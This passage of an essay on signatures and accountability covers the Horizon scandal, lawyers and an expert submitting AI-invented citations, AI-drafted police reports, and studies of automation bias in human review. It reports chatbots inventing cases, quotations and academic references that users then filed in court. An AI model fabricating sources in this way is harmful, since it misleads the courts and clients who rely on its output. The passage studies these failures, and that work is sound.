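That approach is sensible for a watch or a set of traffic lights, whose faults people soon notice, but it works badly for a large computer system whose faults affect a few users at a time. The best evidence of those faults is usually in the owner's records, and the accused may need to show reason to doubt the system before a court will order the owner to hand over those records.

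### Who vouched for Horizon

When the law changed, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the UK. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. They entered each sale or payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If they counted less than this, the Post Office usually demanded that they pay the difference. Some paid with their savings, while others entered false cash figures so that the accounts would balance and they could open the next day.

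Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. It was also Fujitsu's customer for Horizon and had an interest in showing that the system worked.

In some cases, the Post Office treated the accused as having vouched for Horizon's figures. It sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for about £26,000 in apparent losses. Castleton had repeatedly reported problems to the Post Office's helpline, but he had also signed the branch accounts. In 2007 the judge held that because he had signed them, Castleton, who had no lawyer, had to prove that the accounts were wrong. He could not, and had to pay about £321,000 in costs as well. Although his signature could show that he had submitted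 the figures, he had no means of finding out how Horizon had calculated them.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, had a lawyer and an expert when she stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution about how Horizon worked. The defence had asked for more of Horizon's records, but the judge refused to stop the trial over the missing records. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

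Jenkins was closer to the system than almost any other possible witness, and he knew about bugs that he did not mention. Around the time of the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing one that had affected about 60 branches. Notes from a meeting include warnings that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if they learned of the bug, and that it could affect legal cases. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one behind Misra's alleged losses, so it does not explain them, but it would have given the jury a reason to doubt general assurances about the system. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached an expert's duty to the court by not disclosing known bugs, and should not give expert evidence for the Post Office again.

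### What exposed the faults

The subpostmasters finally got a full investigation of Horizon in a civil case. Alan Bates, who had lost a branch in Wales, and 554 others sued the Post Office together. Peter Fraser, a High Court judge, ruled on Horizon's reliability in *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019.

The most important evidence was in Fujitsu's files. Its engineers had kept a log of known errors and thousands of reports on individual faults. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the log. Once the claimants had these records, their expert, Jason Coyne, could compare what the engineers had written at the time with what the Post Office had told subpostmasters. In his judgment, Fraser considered 29 alleged bugs and other defects and found most of them to be real. One was the Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish branch. When a subpostmaster there tried to record a transfer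 of £8,000, the screen froze, and each further press of a key recorded the transfer again. Horizon ended up showing £24,000 too much.

Witnesses also revealed facts that the files did not make obvious. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu witnesses had to correct parts of their evidence after lawyers questioned them using the records. Much of the Post Office's case depended on what Jenkins knew, and several of its witnesses relied on what he had told them, but the Post Office did not call him, so the claimants could not question him.

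Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version introduced in 2010 had also caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon or disclosed its problems, and had in effect made the accused prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

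The investigation that had been missing from the criminal trials was expensive. The Post Office settled with the 555 claimants for £57.75 million just before the judgment, and most of that money went on the costs of bringing the case. A single subpostmaster with a shortfall of £26,000 could not have paid for that investigation.

### Whether a different rule would have helped

The presumption made prosecutions easier to start, because the Post Office could treat a shortfall on the screen as a loss without first showing that Horizon was reliable. But Misra's case shows that the presumption played only a limited role. Her jury heard from experts on both sides, so it did not have to rely on a presumption. Prosecutors also already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office did not fulfil it.

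It is also unclear whether the American proposals would have prevented the convictions. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so the redrafted Rule 707, which is limited to AI, probably would not have covered it. Jenkins would have satisfied a rule that always required an expert. The committee's questions about independent evaluation and access would have been more useful. So would an order like those in the Ontario proposals, if the judge had made one and the Post Office had obeyed it.

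In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, with responses accepted until April. The ministry had the same trouble with scope as the US committee. It suggested excluding from the scope evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, so that prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of every phone. The call for evidence did not change the presumption.

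A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already proposed a less drastic change than bringing back section 69. A party that relied on a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors and records of how its owner managed faults and security. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these records were missing or revealed a problem. In an ordinary case, this might involve little more than sending a file. In Misra's case, the defence would have received Fujitsu's error log before the trial. The proposal still depends on someone checking that the log is complete and honestly saying so.

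## What a signature commits a person to

An attestor, someone who formally vouches for a statement, may be committing to one or more of four things: that the statement is true, that they checked it, that everyone followed the proper process, or only that they accept the consequences if it is wrong. For example, a person who signs a company's statement that its computer system's error log is complete may have read the whole log or asked an engineer about it, or may only be promising to put things right if an entry is missing.

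The table applies this to the report from the automated DNA laboratory.

| What the signer vouches for | What an honest signer needs to know | What a challenger may fairly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Content: "These samples match" | Good reasons to believe that they match | How do you know? |
| Check: "I checked this result" | What they examined, and which errors that could reveal | What did you compare it with, and what could you have missed? |
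| Process: "The laboratory followed its procedure" | What the procedure requires, and how each step went | How do you know that nobody skipped a step? |
| Consequences: "I take responsibility for this report" | What they are agreeing to bear | What will you do if it is wrong? |

A signer can accept the consequences of errors in a biology report without knowing any biology, much as a parent can guarantee a student's rent without seeing the flat. If the report is wrong, people may blame this signer but would learn nothing by asking the signer for reasons. A signer who says they checked the report can answer more questions, though even an honest check can miss an error.

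Many signature lines, like the one on Lee Castleton's branch accounts, leave it unclear which of these the signer means.

### A lawyer's personal duty

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is more explicit about what a signature means. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in their own name. Under the current text, quoted in Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, among other things, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer therefore vouches only for believing the content and having looked into it, so one who makes a reasonable argument and loses has not broken the rule.

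A dispute over a film script led the Supreme Court to consider who owes this duty. Northern Calloway accused Marvel Entertainment Group and others of using his script without permission. Documents seemed to give the defendants the right to use it, so Calloway's lawyer, Ray LeFlore, signed a complaint alleging that they had forged Calloway's signatures. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery and imposed a $100,000 penalty on LeFlore's firm, then later shifted half of it to LeFlore himself.

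Scalia (1989) held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* that only the person who signed could be liable for the penalty. He wrote that a signer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner. By signing, the lawyer represents that the paper is sound and that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that one purpose of the signature was to give the court a person who could answer questions about a paper, perhaps years later, but that lawyers might take more care if their firms could also lose money.

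The rule's drafters adopted Marshall's position on penalties in 1993. A court must now ordinarily hold the firm jointly responsible, but the drafters still described the signer's responsibility as "nondelegable" in their notes.

A reasonable inquiry can be short. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher planted false entries in its directory to catch anyone who copied it, and claimed that ten of them appeared in a rival's directory. A judge's clerk spent about an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no errors. The Court upheld a penalty against the publisher, which could have made the same calls before it signed.

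### Signing for a colleague

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply. Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT, which had invented several of the cases the reply cited.

LoDuca signed below a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the contents were "true and correct". But Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that LoDuca had not read any of the cases and had reviewed the document only for style, "basically looking for a flow", so he could not honestly vouch for its contents.

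Avianca reported that it could not find the cases, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up, and watched LoDuca sign it. There was no evidence that LoDuca asked any questions. In one of the supposed decisions, a claim over a man's death turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, so reading the first few passages would have been enough to raise doubts.

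Judge Castel said that a poor inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that making no inquiry at all supported a finding of bad faith. LoDuca had also lied to get more time, saying he was going on holiday. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the client and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

The judge added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. The duty to answer continues after signing because Rule 11 also covers "later advocating" a paper. Lawyers who learn that a citation is false cannot keep relying on it, even if they believed it when they signed.

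### "We will take full responsibility"

An English case shows that someone can accept the consequences and still refuse to answer. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man who wanted temporary housing from Haringey council in London. When the council's solicitor could not find them, Forey drafted a reply for the law centre that had hired her. The law centre changed "I" and "me" to "we" and sent it. The reply called the citations "cosmetic errors" for which "we will take full responsibility", but said the senders were not obliged to explain further. A High Court judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

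In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) then considered whether to take further action. Forey denied using AI to prepare the document, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. She also maintained that the legal principles were sound, and her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin of the right product. The court replied that this missed the point. To cite a case is to assert that a court decided it, and a reader needs a correct citation to check whether the principle is sound.

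The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. In a second case, heard together with Forey's, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The client accepted responsibility and tried to absolve Hussain, but the court held that the duty to check remained with the lawyer.

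Like LoDuca, Hussain had not checked the material, but the English court did not find that he might be in contempt. Contempt requires knowing that the material is false or having no honest belief that it is true. This stricter test is understandable, since contempt can lead to two years in prison. The court accepted that Hussain had been fooled and sent his case to his professional regulator. It thought Forey might be in contempt, because she had either deliberately included fake cases or wrongly denied using AI, but it left her case to her regulator too, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision.

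The court also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that it may ask what they did to make sure their lawyers understood these duties. As Marshall suggested, the signer's personal duty does not rule out a separate duty for the organisation.

### Special certificates for AI

Some American judges responded to invented citations by requiring another signature. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify that they would not use generative AI to draft any part of a filing, or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Other judges issued similar orders, some of which required lawyers to disclose any use of AI.

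Later that year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for every brief. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the text for accuracy and approved it. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and that using AI would be no excuse.

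Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and two co-authors argued that court orders requiring certificates about AI use largely duplicate Rule 11, define AI unclearly and may discourage lawyers from using helpful tools. Those objections are strong, because a false citation misleads a court in the same way whether it came from a chatbot or from a colleague's bad memory. Supporters could still argue that a certificate warns lawyers like Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", that chatbots invent cases.

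The certificates also required less of the signer than they seemed to. Lawyers had to file Starr's certificate when they first appeared in a case, so they were making a promise about papers they might not have written yet. The Fifth Circuit's certificate would have allowed any human to do the review, whereas *Pavelic* requires the signer's own judgment. LoDuca might well have signed either one, because he trusted Schwartz.

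Since December 2024, whoever signs a written legal argument in Ontario must certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. The requirement applies however the lawyer found the citations. Lauwers, who chairs the province's rules committee, told Wilbur that it had changed the rules "a few times" to require people to certify their citations and the material they submit. This certificate is easier to test than a general promise of accuracy, since a challenger can ask where the signer found each case.

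Its weakness is that a genuine case may not support the argument. Many of the real cases in Hussain's papers did not contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the dispute. Lauwers lists quotations altered by AI among the most common problems in his court, and a lawyer could honestly certify that a case exists without noticing that it is misquoted. He also says that lawyers who rely on AI sometimes cannot explain their own arguments when judges question them, and a certificate about citations would not prevent that.

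### An expert on misinformation

Expert witnesses have more reason than lawyers to vouch for the content of what they sign, because courts rely on their knowledge of the subject. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two people challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. Hancock signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, but it cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

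Hancock explained that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had left himself notes to add citations. The model supplied invented ones, and he did not notice. He apologised but stood by his opinions, and Ellison's office asked to file a corrected version.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration. She accepted that the mistake was unintentional and did not object to experts using AI for research. But Hancock had said he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles, and she expected at least as much care with a document he signed under penalty of perjury.

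There was a reason to exclude the whole declaration, even though Hancock may have known enough to support his opinions without the missing articles. A judge who is not an expert cannot easily tell whether an expert's opinion is right. References are one of the few parts a judge can check directly, and if the witness has not checked them, the judge has reason to doubt the care behind the rest. A challenger could fairly have asked Hancock why he believed his conclusions and whether he had read the articles he cited for them. He could probably have answered the first question well, but not the second.

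Ellison's lawyers did not know that Hancock's declaration contained invented citations. Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. Ontario goes further and requires experts to certify that the authorities and documents cited in their reports are authentic.

### How AI drafts a police report

Police officers usually sign reports about events they witnessed, so they may seem well placed to vouch for the content. Programs can now write the first draft. The best known is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Draft One based on public records and Axon's manuals.

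Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's camera into a narrative. It leaves bracketed gaps that the officer can fill in or delete. The officer edits the draft and signs an acknowledgement that they used Draft One, reviewed the report, and made the changes needed to match their own recollection. They then copy the text into the police department's system. At the time of the investigation, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

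An officer who signs the acknowledgement is mainly vouching that they checked the report against their memory. In King County, Washington, officers must also certify under penalty of perjury that the report's content is accurate. An honest officer may find that difficult, because the microphone can pick up words the officer never heard. The officer could listen to the recording before signing, but that would use up some of the time the program is meant to save.

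Some errors are obvious. Techdirt mentions an AI-written report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Others are easier to miss. Prosecutors in King County saw an otherwise excellent report that named an officer who had not been at the scene.

### Why the first draft matters in court

Suppose a report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". If the officer added those words, they may describe something the officer saw. If Draft One produced them, the program inferred the gesture from sound alone. Under cross-examination, the officer may sincerely claim to have seen the gesture when they are actually remembering the draft, which they read soon after the event and again before the trial.

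A defence lawyer who had the first draft could establish that the program wrote the phrase and ask why the officer kept it. The video might show whether the suspect made a gesture, but not who wrote the sentence. A new draft from the program would not settle that either, because the program might interpret the same recording differently.

The missing draft can also hurt an honest officer. In a September 2024 memo, reproduced in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, King County prosecutor Daniel Clark imagines an officer who defends a report in court until someone proves part of it wrong. The officer blames the AI but has no draft to show that the error came from it. US prosecutors must tell the defence about evidence that casts doubt on a police witness's honesty, so an oversight that looks like a lie could damage the officer's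 credibility in later cases.

Axon chose not to keep the drafts. One of its product managers told police that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches", according to EFF. The company also compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a spokesperson as adding that officers "remain fully responsible for the content". But an officer writes every version in a word processor, while a first draft from Draft One contains claims that no officer has made. Holding the officer responsible for the final text also doesn't show a court which parts the officer observed.

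Draft One's logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, so no one could tell from them whether the officer had changed the draft. Axon also told one Colorado department that a bug had, at least three times, let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread reports.

### California, Utah and the prosecutors

Since January 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663* has applied to police reports written partly or wholly with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 524, in October 2025. Each report must name the program and disclose its use. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts "are true and correct". The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it processed.

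Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement. This protects officers from lawyers who might present a discarded AI sentence as the officer's earlier account. The defence can still compare the draft with the final report, but only to a limited extent, because police have to keep only the first draft. If an officer generated three drafts and used the last, police could discard the second and third.

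Utah's law, in force since May 2025, requires less of the signer than California's. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a report to disclose AI content and its author to certify having "read and reviewed" the report for accuracy. An officer who reads carefully but misses an error has still signed truthfully in Utah, while in California the same officer has vouched for something false, even if honestly. Utah does not require police to keep the draft, so a challenger can ask what the officer reviewed but may have no way to test the answer.

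A second Utah bill would have required police departments to state whether officers could switch off an AI tool's safeguards. It passed the state Senate 28–0 but failed in the House (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026), so the 2025 requirements did not change.

In the memo, Clark went further than either law and refused any police narrative written with the help of AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the King County prosecutor's office as the first in the US to publicly announce such a refusal. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, asked for less, suggesting that officers disclose their use of Draft One. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports, and that the Wayne County prosecutor has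 urged caution.

California's approach would address Clark's worry about officers who cannot prove where an error came from. It would do less about his worry that officers will overlook small errors and certify false reports, since a stored draft helps only if someone compares it with the evidence. Refusing AI-written narratives keeps those errors out of the report, but it takes more of the officers' time, and reports they type themselves contain mistakes too.

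King County's refusal also covers only criminal cases. When someone accused a Seattle police employee of using AI to draft emails and reports of a kind associated with officers' use of force, the city's police watchdog found that the prosecutors' policy did not apply.

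## Whether required signers and witnesses find errors

King County's prosecutors refused AI-assisted police reports because they expected officers to overlook mistakes and sign anyway. Researchers can measure how often people do this, and have mostly studied whether reviewers catch errors before anyone acts on them. A required signature could also make people use the machine more carefully, because they expect to answer for its output. If an error still gets through, the signature identifies someone to blame. An insurance doctor who approves a computer's decisions without opening the files catches no errors, but may still be blamed for the decisions later.

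### Following a machine against better evidence

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to steer, watch a set of gauges and follow their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the monitor sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

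The monitor gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none. The monitor also failed to announce six events. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18.

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The students showed it even though they guessed that only about 82 per cent of the monitor's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for the students who had no monitor. A machine can therefore improve the total result while making its user worse at noticing its mistakes. Researchers have to look at the cases where the machine is wrong to find out what a human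 reviewer adds.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later tested whether having to answer for the result would help. Students made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable. This is some of the most direct experimental support for requiring a person to answer for the result.

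In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's reminder may have added little. The same could be true of a forensic analyst who has signed reports for twenty years.

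In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with the help of an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The result agrees with the 2000 study, although each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students if the groups were equal in size.

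### Who will ask the questions

Accountability can also make people think less carefully. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that accountability encourages self-criticism only under fairly specific conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in how it turned out.

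Tetlock calls the useful response to accountability "preemptive self-criticism", in which people look for the weak points in their own view before anyone else can. But people who already know what the audience wants to hear can just say it, and those who have committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said. Tetlock told Government Executive in a 2017 interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume from the US National Academies, warns that accountability "is no panacea" for the errors of intelligence agencies and recommends field trials before any reform.

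Cross-examination meets several of these conditions. An analyst cannot be sure what a defence lawyer will attack, and the lawyer will ask how the analyst reached the result. But most prosecutions end in a guilty plea, so an analyst who signs a report usually has reason to expect no questions. A reviewer who answers only to a manager with a backlog knows what that manager wants. An officer who starts from an AI system's draft reads the system's account before settling on their own.

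### Paying people to check

Recent trials of people reviewing AI output rarely require the reviewers to answer for it. Most instead vary the money at stake, which is easier to do in an online experiment and at least makes mistakes costly.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to explain why even a rational, well-informed reviewer may accept too many wrong answers. The reviewer can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. *P*_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and *P*_H is the chance that the reviewer would be right after doing the work. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and doing the work costs effort λ. The reviewer does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

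*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the reviewer would be right 90 per cent of the time by working the problem out, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to $10, working the problem out is worth an extra $1, a tenth of the total. A reviewer who needs $2 to make the effort worthwhile will accept the AI's answer, despite being better at the task. Raising the penalty by $20 makes the work worth $3, so the reviewer does it.

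In this model, a legal duty to answer raises the penalty. But the model assumes that every mistake comes to light. If few do, the reviewer will discount the penalty accordingly, and even a severe penalty may have little effect.

Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people identify distorted images with an AI system's advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus whenever they chose to solve an image themselves and got it right. With the flat bonus, the share of images on which people simply accepted the AI's answer fell from 51 to 13 per cent, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3 to 63.2 per cent. In 45 per cent of cases, people in this group chose to solve the image and then gave the same answer as the AI. Some of this was honest agreement, but participants also admitted to claiming the bonus when they already agreed with the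 AI. An employer who counted independent reviews would have seen a large improvement, even though accuracy had not improved.

A third group could earn a larger bonus only on images where the AI was not confident. Their overall accuracy rose only to 65.3 per cent, but on images that people usually identify better than the AI does, it rose from 50 to 57 per cent. Rewarding extra work therefore helped only when the reward was for cases where that work was likely to matter.

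Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly instructed to get some of them wrong. Only 20 per cent of people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong rejected its answer. The figure was 42 per cent in a group that was paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group also accepted slightly more of the assistant's correct answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

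The experiment, which had 450 participants, did not test the money and the feedback separately. That matters for signers because they may have a lot to lose but seldom find out right away that they have approved something false. A lawyer may learn months later that a citation was wrong, and a forensic analyst may never learn that a match was wrong.

Time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. The hurried group followed the assistant's wrong answers 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the others. Without the assistant, the hurried group solved 33 per cent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the others. A hurried reviewer may therefore be less able to find the correct answer even after deciding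 not to trust the assistant.

### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot tell whether an output is right should refuse to sign it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people would similarly decline to answer questions. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people skip any question. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong.

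In one experiment with 843 people, those without AI declined to answer 32 per cent of the questions, while those with it declined 2 per cent. The researchers then told some participants that they would gain ten cents for each correct answer and lose ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them before every question. Among these participants, those without AI declined 41 per cent of the questions and those with it declined 8 per cent.

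Money also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11 to 16 per cent. People without AI got 27 or 28 per cent right, whether or not money was at stake. In an earlier experiment, access to AI had also roughly doubled people's confidence, so asking reviewers whether they are sure may not reveal much. The questions were chosen to exaggerate the danger, since reviewers normally work with systems that are right more often. But a reviewer's ability to refuse matters most when the AI is wrong, and people almost stopped using that ability in those cases.

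### Required reasons and better displays

Some rules require reviewers to give reasons or supply a correction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. Everyone could mark a figure as wrong, but half of them then had to enter the right one. Those people missed more of the wrong figures but also flagged fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. They had a reason to agree with the AI system, because only disagreeing took extra work. A rule that makes reviewers explain a rejection but not an approval would give them the same reason to approve.

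A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference in this study, perhaps because most people did not expect to win it or were already doing their best. The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82 per cent of the errors in which the figure was misspelt, but 31 per cent of those they could recognise only if they understood the rules for classifying emissions. Signers may similarly notice the name of an officer who was not at the scene but miss a wrong assumption about how DNA mixes.

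Showing reviewers more information does not reliably help either. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected between 35 and 44 per cent of an AI system's wrong advice, depending on how the researchers displayed it. Richer displays affected how often people agreed with the AI but did not help them tell when it was wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People missed small but important errors in the agents' long logs. A new display that set out each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

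Expertise helps people find an AI system's errors, but only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI system gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent. When the system gave only written reasoning for its wrong answer, the tutors had no significant advantage.

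These experiments mostly used online volunteers who stood to lose very little, and none put a participant's licence or liberty at risk. A lawyer facing a professional penalty may well take more care than someone facing the loss of ten cents. But the studies show that including a person in a process, or even paying them, is weak evidence that they will find its errors.

### The claim about signing first

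In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published what seemed to be strong evidence that signatures affect honesty. People who signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, supposedly lied less than people who signed at the bottom. Two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurance company supported this. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles, which suggested they were more honest, because higher mileage can mean a higher premium. Government agencies began moving the signature line to the top of their forms.

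Later experiments found no benefit from signing first. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), by the original authors and two colleagues, reported five further experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct repeat of one of the laboratory studies with 1,235. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the data from the insurance experiment. For example, the reported miles were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped, whereas in real data a few people drive very far and most do not. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

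The failed result concerned where a signature goes, so it does not show that signing has no effect. It also concerned people who already knew the truth. A driver can read the mileage from the dashboard and only has to decide whether to report it honestly. A reviewer who signs an AI system's report may be honest and still not know that it is wrong, so a signature that made people more truthful would not necessarily help them find errors.

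### One signature a minute

Laboratory studies usually give people time to look at each case, but real signers may not have it. In 2010, during the US foreclosure crisis, Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage became known for testifying that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during normal working hours. Many were affidavits in which he swore that he had personal knowledge of a borrower's debt. When a lawyer for a borrower in Maine questioned him, Stephan acknowledged that he checked some of the figures but did not read the rest, and that he did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had.

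Several employees at DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, signed as "Linda Green", so the signature did not even identify the signer. The name appears in different handwriting on documents across the country. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison after admitting to a scheme that produced more than a million improperly signed documents.

When federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files, they found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a modified loan. The affidavit was supposed to mean that someone had read the file carefully, and anyone who did could have noticed the problem.

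In 2023, the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a computer program to identify claims in which a test or treatment was not on its approved list for the patient's diagnosis. A doctor then signed the denials in batches. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

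Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. The 1.2-second average also does not show how many denials were wrong, which would require a proper review of a sample. But no doctor can consider a patient's records in that time, so the doctors who signed the denials could hardly have caught any errors the program made. Few patients would have caught them either, since Cigna had estimated for one of the tests that only about 5 per cent would appeal.

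The foreclosure signatures did at least give a lawyer someone to question, and the answers exposed a practice that affected thousands of other borrowers. A signature can therefore help people discover a faulty system even if the signer caught no errors.

Requiring a signature can also direct blame at the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When a doctor signs 60,000 decisions a month because an employer expects it, both are partly to blame, but only the doctor's name is on the signature line.

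### Counting invented citations

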